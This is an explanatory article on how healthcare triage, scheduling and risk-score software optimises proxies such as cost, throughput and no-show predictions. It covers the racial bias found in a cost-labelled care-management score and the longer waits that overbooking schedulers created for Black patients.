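# Throughput targets as proxy objectives in AI triage and scheduling systems

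## What does a triage or scheduling system optimise?

Hospitals, clinics, ambulance services and health insurers rarely have the staff, beds or money to treat everyone at once, so they must decide who gets what care, and when. Software now makes or shapes many of these decisions. Each program has an objective, a quantity that its builders or managers want to maximise or minimise, such as minutes of waiting or the number of empty appointment slots. An objective has to be something a computer can count. It often leaves out how ill patients are and how much care would help them, and most of the argument about these systems is about the difference between what is counted and what is left out.

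Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom to see first. In an emergency department, a nurse does this after quickly assessing each new arrival. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual American arrangement, in which the nurse gives each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most acute) to 5 (least acute). Treatment beds then go to patients largely by level and time of arrival. The dangerous error is under-triage, which means ranking a patient as less urgent than they are.

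England is moving part of this work to an AI tool in the NHS App, the health service's app for patients. The tool asks questions that change with the patient's earlier answers. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, it then either directs the patient to a family doctor, pharmacy, emergency department, community service or self-care advice, or passes the answers to clinicians, who set the priority themselves. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* gives the tool's name as My NHS GP.

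Scheduling matches patients to times, rooms and clinicians. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that Rapid Health's Smart Triage lets more than a million patients book appointments through the NHS App. Other scheduling programs predict no-shows (booked patients who do not attend). A clinic that expects a no-show may overbook, giving the same slot to more than one patient.

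Allocation means deciding who receives care that is too scarce or too expensive to give everyone who might want it. American hospitals commonly use a readmission-risk score, which estimates each patient's chance of coming back to hospital, to choose whom to follow up. Insurers also allocate care through prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before certain treatments.

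### How many hospitals and insurers use them

The best recent count comes from a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, weighted to represent the country, which Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. They found that 53% of hospitals used AI to help with scheduling, for instance by predicting no-shows, 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, and 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare. Three in ten used generative AI to draft prior authorization requests, so some hospitals, as well as insurers, now use software in that process.

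Scheduling has grown quickly. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) puts its share at 51% in 2023 and 67% in 2024. The 2024 figure covers only hospitals that already used some predictive AI, which were 71% of all hospitals that year. The share of all hospitals in 2024 was therefore a little under half, compared with the 53% for 2025. The comparison is rough because the earlier survey asked only about AI that worked through the hospital's electronic record system.

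*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports on a survey of 93 insurers by the insurance regulators of sixteen states. Of these companies, 86 used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. That figure is somewhat inflated because the regulators counted ordinary regression models as AI. For policies sold to individuals, 52 companies reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and 9 for denying them.

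My NHS GP is at an earlier stage. NHS England expects it to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year of the July 2026 announcement and every user of the app by April 2028.

### Need, benefit and the things that get written down

Need means how ill a patient is and what care the illness calls for, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Benefit is how much better the patient would fare with the care than without it. Patients with greater need often benefit more, but not always. A patient in the last days of an incurable disease is gravely ill and may gain almost nothing from an intensive care bed, while someone with a simple bacterial infection may be far less ill and recover fully because of antibiotics. Systems that rank by need and by benefit would put these two patients in opposite orders, even when both systems work correctly.

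Throughput is the number of patients or cases a service handles per unit of time. Waiting time, length of stay and slot use are throughput measures, which describe speed and the use of capacity. If a clinic has ten slots in a morning, its slot use is 100% when ten healthy people come for routine checks, and 80% when eight seriously ill people come and two slots stay empty. The clinic may well do more good in the second case, even though its slot use is lower.

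A proxy is a measurable quantity that an organisation uses in place of the one that matters to it. Throughput measures are often proxies for good care. Cost can also be one, although it measures neither speed nor capacity.

Cost, time and slot use are easy to measure because services record them in the course of routine work. An insurer records the amount when it pays a bill, and a booking system records when each patient checks in and which slots are filled. These records cover every patient the service handles, in the same units, and nobody has to exercise judgement to produce them. *Artificial intelligence in outpatient management*, a study at a teaching hospital in Shenzhen with about 3.2 million outpatient visits a year, used two years of registration records to train models that forecast patient numbers. The records included consultation times, patient counts and departments. These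 fields are suitable for forecasting how busy a day will be, but they don't include how ill the patients were.

Need is not recorded automatically in this way. Someone has to examine the patient and judge their need, and two clinicians may disagree. There is also no common unit for comparing a failing kidney with a suicidal crisis. Need is especially hard to judge at triage, when staff know least about the patient. A patient who gives up in a telephone queue before being examined may leave a record of the call's length but no diagnosis.

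Benefit is even harder to record. It is the difference between a patient's outcome with the care and their outcome without it, and each patient experiences only one of the two. Hospital databases therefore don't record it, but researchers can estimate it by comparing groups of similar patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

### The label, the cost function and the target

An objective can enter a system at three points, and different people usually control each of them.

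A prediction model gets its objective from its label, the recorded outcome it is trained to predict. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels of past cases. For example, a triage model with hospital admission as its label ranks patients by how likely doctors are to admit them, which depends on free beds and local habit as well as illness. Admission is a common label. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and found models that predicted admission, and others that predicted critical care or deterioration. Label choice bias is the systematic error that arises when the label differs from what the user wants to know, as when a risk score predicts spending but its users treat it as a measure of illness.

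The usual checks do not catch this error because they compare a model's predictions with the label itself. One of them is calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual values of an outcome, either overall or within a group of patients. If a model gives a hundred people a 20% chance of admission and twenty of them are admitted, it is well calibrated for those people. Accuracy is also measured against the label. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of American hospitals with predictive AI evaluated accuracy for at least some of their models in 2024, but a hospital cannot learn from such a test whether it has the right label. It may not have chosen the label either, since 80% of these hospitals used models from the supplier of their electronic records.

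A scheduler gets its objective from a cost function, a formula that scores every possible plan. The program then searches for the plan with the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues designed a program that orders hospital beds and adds to the score for each waiting patient and each empty bed. It is a useful example because its design choices are easy to see.

The problem they address is boarding. In most emergency departments, staff request a ward bed only after a doctor has decided to admit the patient. The patient then boards, meaning that he or she stays in the emergency department, sometimes for hours, while the hospital finds a bed and a care team. The proposed program would look at the whole department at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. For each patient it would take a predicted probability of admission and a prediction of when the decision will come, and from these it would work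 out how many extra beds to request in advance. In simplified form, the cost for one period is

C = w₁ × B + w₂ × E + w₃ × g(a)

where B is the number of boarding patients, E is the number of prepared beds that stand empty, and a is the number of beds in the new request. The function g rises faster and faster as a grows, which discourages sudden large requests that would disrupt the wards. The program seeks the policy with the lowest expected total cost over time, with later periods counting for less.

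The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much of one problem the hospital will accept to avoid another. Consider a single bed, ignoring the last term. If p is the chance that a patient will need the bed, requesting it carries an expected penalty of (1 − p) × w₂, for an empty bed, and not requesting it carries one of p × w₁, for a boarding patient. The request is worthwhile when p exceeds w₂ / (w₁ + w₂). With equal weights, the program requests the bed once admission is more likely than not. If a manager weights an empty bed three times as heavily as a boarding patient, the threshold rises to 75% and more patients wait in corridors, although nothing medical has changed.

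Cheng and colleagues call the choice of cost structure one of the main challenges of the problem, and they leave managers to tune the weights. Tuning cannot add a quantity that the formula lacks. B is a head count, so a boarding patient with a broken wrist adds as much to it as one with a spreading infection.

The last route is through management. A throughput target is a required level of a throughput measure, such as a maximum stay in the emergency department. If a hospital must move every emergency patient on within four hours, the nurse in charge and the bed-management program both work to that limit, whatever the program's label or cost function. The target need not appear in the code, because managers choose which software to buy, how to set it and whether to keep it, and they base those decisions on the measures they are held accountable for.

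The trial of My NHS GP, at a practice in Sussex, shows how this happens without anyone intending harm. NHS England called the trial successful and reported a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone, with patient satisfaction holding steady. Pulse described the success as a reduction in demand on GP services. The tool's stated purpose is broader, to let those most in need of a GP appointment have one sooner. NHS England's announcement gives no figure for this and no rate of under-triage. The phone queue could shrink whether the triage was excellent or poor. Patient satisfaction serves as a balancing measure, which managers track beside the target because it would reveal harm from pursuing it. It is a weak one, since a patient wrongly sent to a pharmacy may be content for a day or two.

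Goodhart's law is the warning people most often attach to targets. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for the Reserve Bank of Australia that a pattern found in past statistics is liable to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

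### When efficiency is care

Higher throughput can benefit patients. A clinic cannot save an unused appointment for later, so when a patient fails to attend and nobody takes the slot, someone on the waiting list misses care that the clinic has already paid for. Software designed for efficiency can also take account of illness. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, lists patient urgency among the inputs a scheduling system can use, along with doctors' availability, equipment and the expected length of a procedure.

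The two interests coincide in the case of boarding. Earlier studies cited by Cheng and colleagues link long boarding to worse health outcomes, and a boarding patient occupies a bed that the next emergency patient needs. In their simulation, built on data from a large emergency department, early bed requests cut the average boarding time of admitted patients by 30–70% and the average stay of all emergency patients by 6–15%, while prepared beds stood idle for only modest periods. The simulation did not measure health, so the evidence that patients benefit comes from the earlier studies, but shortening a patient's wait in a corridor when the ward bed is ready seems unlikely to harm anyone.

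Remote triage, in which a clinician assesses the patient by telephone or video, offers similar evidence from working services. Ashour and El-Banna found reports that it shortened the time to clinical assessment by 15–40% and lowered the share of patients who left without being seen by 2 to 8 percentage points. Patients who leave unseen have needs that nobody has assessed, and a faster service can assess more of them before they leave.

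## What happened when predicted cost stood in for medical need?

A risk score can predict spending accurately and still misjudge which patients are sickest. Suppose medical need can be measured in units, and doctors and hospitals spend $1,000 a year per unit on one group of an insurer's members but $700 per unit on another, perhaps because the second group lives further from a clinic. The insurer offers extra nursing to anyone with a predicted cost of $7,000 or more. Members of the first group qualify at 7 units of need, while members of the second qualify only at 10. A member of the first group with 7 units therefore gets extra nursing, but a sicker member of the second group with 9 units doesn't.

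More accurate predictions would not change this, because the example already assumes perfect ones. In general, if the cut-off is T dollars, people qualify at T / c units of need, where c is what the health system spends per unit of need on people like them. The less the system spends on a group, the sicker members of that group must be to qualify, which is the simplest form of label choice bias.

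Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) found racial bias in a commercial score that American hospitals were using to allocate extra care. Outside researchers can rarely examine such products closely because the companies keep the details secret. This team had the score's inputs, label and output, as well as the patients' later bills and medical records.

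### The programme and the score

The study took place at a large academic hospital with a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The staff are expensive, so a hospital can enrol only a small fraction of its patients.

The hospital also had a financial interest in the choice. All the patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, which shift some of the financial risk of their care from the insurer to the hospital. A programme that kept patients out of the emergency department could help them and save the hospital money.

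To choose among them, the hospital used a score based on each patient's insurance claims from the previous year. The inputs were age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed past costs, but not race. The score was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the primary care doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help.

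Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. They left Hispanic patients and other groups out of the main comparison. The patients averaged 51 years old. About 71% had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

Cost was an ordinary choice of label. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted it. Cost was also convenient because the data didn't need cleaning before use, as Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician and the study's lead author, pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Sick people also generally cost more than healthy ones. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers were applying tools of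 this general kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers first compared the costs of Black and White patients with the same score, over the year the score was meant to predict, and found them similar. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. A hospital that checked the score's calibration by race, using cost as the label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

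Health gave a different answer. At the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. If R is the score, C the following year's cost and H the number of active chronic conditions, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

where E[C | R, Black] means the average cost of Black patients with score R, and the other terms follow the same pattern.

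Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that, at equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the preceding months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to calculate that gaps of this size correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

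The explanation is the same as in the two-group example. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 less a year per Black patient than per White patient. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers controlled for the specific conditions patients had. The system also spent less on specialists and inpatient surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

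The averages alone would not have revealed this. Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients (an average percentile of 52 against 50) and cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). But they were much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2. Dividing cost by conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The calculation is crude because people with no chronic illness also have medical costs, but the ratio is almost exactly the 7 to 10 of the invented example.

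Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that go with poverty, such as transport, childcare and jobs that are hard to leave for an appointment, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. Their study does not establish how much each cause contributed at this hospital, but the score is biased whatever the mix, because any cause that lowers spending at a given level of illness also lowers the score.

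To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and stopped when the next pair was equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure became the study's best-known result. It measures how large the disparity was. Because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have that year, which no one could have known in advance, a hospital could not have reached 46.5% just by installing a better model, as the team's next experiment shows.

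### Three labels for the same patients

The researchers trained three new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The models had the same kinds of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

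| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the label it was trained on, though the differences in performance were modest. But changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group, even though the training method stayed the same and the models did not use race.

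The avoidable-cost column matters to anyone who thinks cost is the proper objective. A hospital that pays for its patients' care may reasonably want to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was part of the programme's purpose. But a care manager cannot save the cost of treatment the patient needs anyway. These programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that end in the emergency department or a hospital bed, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. On that view, total cost was a poor label even for saving money, and the hospital should have targeted avoidable cost. The model trained on avoidable cost captured more of it than the total-cost model did and also selected more Black patients. Even the model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of avoidable cost, close to the total-cost model's 18.7%.

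In the experiment, relabelling brought the Black share of the top group to 26.7%, a more realistic indication of what it can achieve than 46.5%. The difference arises partly because future illness is hard to predict from last year's claims.

### What the doctors corrected

Doctors decided whether to enrol most of the patients the score flagged, and they could know things about a patient that never appear in an insurance claim. If they had consistently picked the sicker patients, the bias in the score might have done little damage.

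The hospital enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. To see how the doctors' choices had affected this share, the researchers simulated enrolment without them, keeping the number enrolled from each percentile of the score the same but picking the individuals at random. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. The difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test, so the doctors' small correction may have been due to chance.

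When the researchers instead chose the patients with the worst predicted health from each percentile, the Black share rose to 26.9%. When they ignored the commercial score and enrolled the 1.3% of patients with the worst predicted health, the share was 29.2%. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted cost gave 17.2%.

The illness figures are at least as informative as the racial ones. The patients who entered the programme had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the population, about the same as the 3.4% in a random draw. Choosing by predicted health within each percentile would have reached 6.4%, nearly twice as much, with the same number of places. The actual enrolment was not random, however, since enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, against 4.4% for the randomly chosen ones. Something other than the number of conditions was therefore influencing who enrolled.

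This does not prove that the doctors chose badly. Administrative rules also affected enrolment. Patients in nursing homes were not eligible, for instance, and the practice a patient attended made a difference. Some patients may have declined, and doctors may have passed over very ill people whom they thought a care manager could not help. The simulations cannot separate these possibilities, but they make it hard to argue that a doctor's review was enough to make up for the wrong label at this hospital.

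### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

After finishing their work, the researchers contacted the company that made the score. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with equal scores.

The two sides then tried replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label bias is fixable, and said they were working unpaid with the company to include improvements in a later version.

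A large improvement was to be expected, because the researchers built a measure of health into the new score's label and then judged the score by chronic conditions. The 84% figure shows that the company could use its existing tools to remove most of the disparity it had chosen to measure, but not how much better the new score would have been at finding the people the programme could help.

### How well does the study hold up?

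The study's most obvious limit is that it describes one hospital. The company's replication best addresses this because it covered a national population, although only people with commercial insurance. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* examined a poorer population, nearly two million people in three states who had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In 2016, Black enrollees had lower spending than White enrollees and used fewer services, but went to emergency departments much more often. These differences persisted between patients of the same clinicians, so they are not explained by Black patients attending different practices. However, Black enrollees had higher rates of preventive screening, which fits less neatly with their lower use of services overall.

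Independent studies of the scores themselves are scarcer. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for the US government, screened 11,500 publications and found only one study of algorithms for high-risk care management, by Obermeyer and colleagues. The reviewers rated its risk of bias as moderate, as they did for most of the studies they included on the effects of algorithms. They also cautioned that studies of this type model what an algorithm would do, so the results may not apply to clinics where staff depart from its recommendations. That caution applies less here, because the hospital was using the score and the researchers could examine who was enrolled. But nobody followed the sicker Black patients who missed a place to find out what happened to them. The study therefore establishes unequal access to a programme,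 and the damage to health is an inference from that.

A chronic condition also enters the medical record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so they probably had more undiagnosed illness. If so, the true gap in illness was wider than the condition counts suggest, and a model trained on those counts would still underestimate the needs of some of the patients it was meant to identify. The laboratory results help because a test can detect high blood sugar in a patient with no diabetes diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

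Enrolment may also distort the cost label. The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released a synthetic dataset that imitates them. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) used it to compare cost with chronic conditions, and found that cost misclassified patients at substantially different rates inside and outside the programme. This could be because closer supervision leads to more tests and treatment, and so to higher bills at the same level of illness. Since past cost was one of the score's inputs, enrolled patients could then find it easier to stay in the programme.

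The most doubtful assumption is that the patients with the greatest need would also benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues say that health systems make this assumption, but a care manager may be unable to help someone with eight chronic conditions. The assumption is more plausible for the laboratory findings, since doctors can often lower blood pressure and blood sugar with drugs and regular attention. It can also be tested. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* followed Medicaid patients in 2024 who were all in the top 30% for predicted emergency or hospital use, to compare choosing by risk with choosing by expected benefit within that group. A hospital that wants to choose the patients who would benefit most could find that neither cost nor a count of illnesses identifies them.

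None of these objections rescues total cost as a label. They bear on what should replace it.

### Optum's answer and New York's letter

The paper did not name the product, but Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro. It is sold by Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro also used more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors could address.

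Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" in a statement to reporters, which is preserved in the AI Incident Database. The company said that cost was only one of many pieces of information clients should use to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The first reply is true, but it supports the researchers' criticism. They had never disputed that the model predicted cost. They objected that hospitals used the prediction to decide who needed help. The second reply is stronger, because a supplier cannot control how each customer uses its product, and other hospitals may have made better use of the clinical measures. But the one hospital with published evidence did show its doctors additional information, and the patients they enrolled had no more chronic conditions than patients chosen at random would have had.

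New York's superintendent of financial services, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, reacted at once, writing to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019. They called on the company to investigate the algorithm and either show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes them as writing that the results were unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". The officials also wrote that the algorithm used past spending to "triage and diagnose" patients, which overstated what it did. Impact Pro helped to choose people for extra support, and a low score did not deny anyone a diagnosis or ordinary treatment. Still, the officials held the company that sold the score responsible, regardless of how its customers used it.

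Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

### Cost scores after 2019

*How software infuses racism into U.S. health care* (Ross, 2020), an investigation for the health news site STAT, reported that at least half a dozen other commonly used products predicted cost in a similar way to Optum's. In one case Ross examined, the algorithm gave a White patient a score four times higher than that of a Black patient with very similar health problems. None of the makers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities.

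One supplier tested its own scores and got a different result. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two cost-prediction models that their company, the actuarial firm Milliman, sells for use with Medicare patients. They scored 135,247 Black patients and an equal number of White patients of similar ages, then counted chronic conditions in the following year. Among the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients averaged 21.5 conditions and White patients 21.7. With the other model, both groups averaged 22.1. In 10,000 random resamplings of the first model's data, the difference between Black and White patients in this top group never exceeded 5%.

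Rode and Leida suggest that the design of the models explains this. The models do not use a patient's past costs as an input and make little use of past procedures, so low past spending lowers a score less. That may be right, but their figures also fit another explanation, which they do not discuss. In the age-matched sample, Black and White patients had nearly the same number of chronic conditions (9.4 and 9.3), and the Black patients cost more ($978 a month against $915). In Obermeyer's hospital, Black patients cost much less than equally ill White patients. If spending per unit of illness is not lower for one group, the arithmetic at the start of this section gives no reason to expect bias against that group, whatever the inputs. Telling the two explanations apart would require adding past cost to the Milliman models and rerunning them on the same patients.

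The researchers acknowledge that the test had weaknesses. They had no laboratory results, so they could count conditions but not compare their severity, and they could not capture undiagnosed illnesses. Both the scores and the counts came from insurance claims, so a patient who rarely saw a doctor would look healthy on both. The result is still useful because it shows that a cost label does not produce the same racial gap everywhere, and a hospital cannot infer the size of its own problem from the 2019 study.

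The 2019 paper describes a successful trial of a new label for Impact Pro and a plan to use it, but it is unclear whether Optum ever sold a version with that label. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today", and that many developers still claimed their cost predictors measured "health risks" or "health needs". Obermeyer has a stake in the subject, as a co-founder of a company that runs a free service for evaluating algorithms, but he has also worked with regulators and with the manufacturer, and is better placed than most to know.

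The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is thinner. The hospital survey by Richwine and colleagues counted AI that identifies high-risk outpatients, but did not separate models that predict cost from those that predict illness. Researchers still treat the use of cost as a stand-in for need as a current problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the recurrent failures that ethics reviewers should look for. Some hospitals and insurers probably still choose patients by predicted cost, but nobody has published a count.

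Much of the later research returns to the original case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used it to test a method for detecting a biased label with data from about a thousand patients, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examined how the choice of inputs affects the result when the label is wrong. Such work can test the 2019 study's reasoning, but it can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere.

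The most recent re-examination, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), trained new models on cost and on the number of chronic conditions, then compared their errors in predicting illness. Training on chronic conditions instead of cost reduced the gap in error between Black and White patients by about 0.47 conditions, which supports the original finding. The comparison also found a disparity that the 2019 paper had not reported. The cost model overestimated women's chronic conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so a man was likely to be sicker than a woman with the same predicted cost. A hospital that checked its cost score only for racial bias would have missed this disparity, which the model trained on chronic conditions did not have.

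## Who waits when a clinic schedules to keep its doctors busy?

The problem with the cost score was its label. A no-show model has a better label, because the clinic wants to know who will miss an appointment and its records show who missed past ones. But a clinic can predict attendance fairly well and still make some patients wait longer than others, because the predictions go into a scheduling program whose cost function determines who waits.

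### The price of a minute

Appointment scheduling has a standard objective. In simplified form, the cost of one clinic session is

C = a × W + b × I + c × O

where W is the total time patients wait beyond their appointment times, I is the time the doctor sits idle, and O is the overtime after the session should have ended. The weights a, b and c set the price of a minute of each. Nobody knows in advance who will come or how long each consultation will take, so the program looks for the schedule with the lowest cost on average.

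Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi (2026), in *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions*, use a detailed version of this formula. Following earlier studies, they count a minute of the doctor's idle time as equal to 1, 5 or 10 minutes of a patient's waiting, and a minute of overtime as equal to one and a half idle minutes. With the weight set at 10, a schedule scores better if it keeps a patient waiting nine minutes to spare the doctor one idle minute. That can be reasonable, since an idle doctor is treating nobody, but it is a choice in which the waiting patient has no say.

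Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi multiply the delay a patient would face by the predicted probability that the patient attends, because patients who don't attend don't wait. A ten-minute delay therefore counts as nine minutes for a patient with a 90% chance of attending and six for one with a 60% chance. The calculation is correct, but it gives less weight to delays for patients who are less likely to come. In computer-generated sessions of 10 to 14 patients, accounting for how no-show risk varied by patient and time of day cut the total cost by 67% on average, so clinics have a strong reason to use individual predictions.

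W counts only the time a patient waits on the day of the appointment. The formula leaves out illness and the weeks spent waiting for the appointment. The 2026 model does use health data, including the number of chronic conditions, but only to predict how long a consultation will last. Its starting estimate is about 22 minutes for a patient in poor health and 9 for one in excellent health, but it gives a minute of waiting the same weight for both.

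### Four patients and three slots

Suppose a doctor has three 20-minute slots and four patients. Two attend with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.6. The doctor's idle time would be high if the clinic turned one patient away, so it double-books the last slot, where overrunning cannot delay later patients. If both patients in that slot attend, the doctor sees them in random order and one waits 20 minutes. The expected waiting time is therefore 20 minutes multiplied by the probability that both attend.

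| Patients sharing the last slot | Chance that both attend | Expected waiting, in minutes | Average wait of each one who attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unreliable (0.6 and 0.6) | 0.36 | 7.2 | 6 minutes |
| One of each (0.6 and 0.9) | 0.54 | 10.8 | 9 minutes (unreliable), 6 minutes (reliable) |
| Both reliable (0.9 and 0.9) | 0.81 | 16.2 | 9 minutes |

The program picks the unreliable pair, and changing the weights would not help those patients, because expected waiting, overtime and idle time are all lowest for that pair. When both patients come, the doctor also works 20 minutes of overtime, so expected overtime equals expected waiting. Expected idle time equals expected overtime because the four patients together need an average of 60 minutes in a 60-minute session.

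An unreliable patient who attends will find the other one there 60% of the time, and then has an even chance of going second. Unreliable patients who attend therefore wait an average of 6 minutes, while reliable patients never wait. All of the waiting falls on people who attended even though the clinic expected them to be less likely to come.

Patients who are likely to miss appointments may also be in greater need. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, cites research that linked missed primary care appointments to as much as a threefold increase in mortality, after adjustment for patients' other illnesses, and to more than an eightfold increase among patients with mental health conditions. Even if missed appointments don't cause the deaths, a patient with a high no-show risk may be one a doctor would particularly want to see.

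The formula uses patients' total waiting time, regardless of how unevenly it is divided among them. *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024) instead limits each patient's worst-case wait.

### Longer waits for Black patients

If members of one racial group miss more appointments, a scheduler can give them worse slots without any information about race. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied this at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher no-show probability than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at the clinic, which is on the US East Coast, according to a news report on the paper (Jercich, *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*). State-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in the data wait about 30% longer than the others. Black patients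 were more likely to get a double-booked slot or the one right after it, where delays spill over.

The result concerns one clinic's patients, but INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a press release from the journal's publisher, generalized it to waits at "doctors' offices and other healthcare facilities". A clinic with a smaller difference in attendance, or one that doesn't overbook, would have a smaller gap in waits or none.

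The researchers' remedy was to change the first term of the formula. Their "race-aware" objective replaces the waiting time of all patients with that of the racial group expected to wait longest. In simplified form,

C = a × max(W₁, W₂) + b × I + c × O

where W₁ and W₂ are the waiting times of the two groups. Only the worse-off group's wait now affects the cost, so the program can lower the first term by shifting some waiting to the other group, until the two are about equal. This eliminated the disparity at a similar total cost.

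Some clinics cannot eliminate the disparity in waits without making their schedules less efficient, although BWHI (2019), the Black Women's Health Imperative, whose president co-wrote the paper, quotes Michele Samorani as saying that eliminating it "comes at no cost". In the four-patient example, suppose the unreliable pair belong to one group and the reliable pair to the other. If one patient from each group shares the last slot, the unreliable group's average wait falls from 6 minutes to 4.5 and the reliable group's rises from 0 to 3, which is much fairer. But expected waiting, idle time and overtime each rise from 7.2 minutes to 10.8. A real clinic has more patients and far more ways to arrange them, and presumably many of its possible schedules are about equally efficient, which lets the program choose a fairer one.

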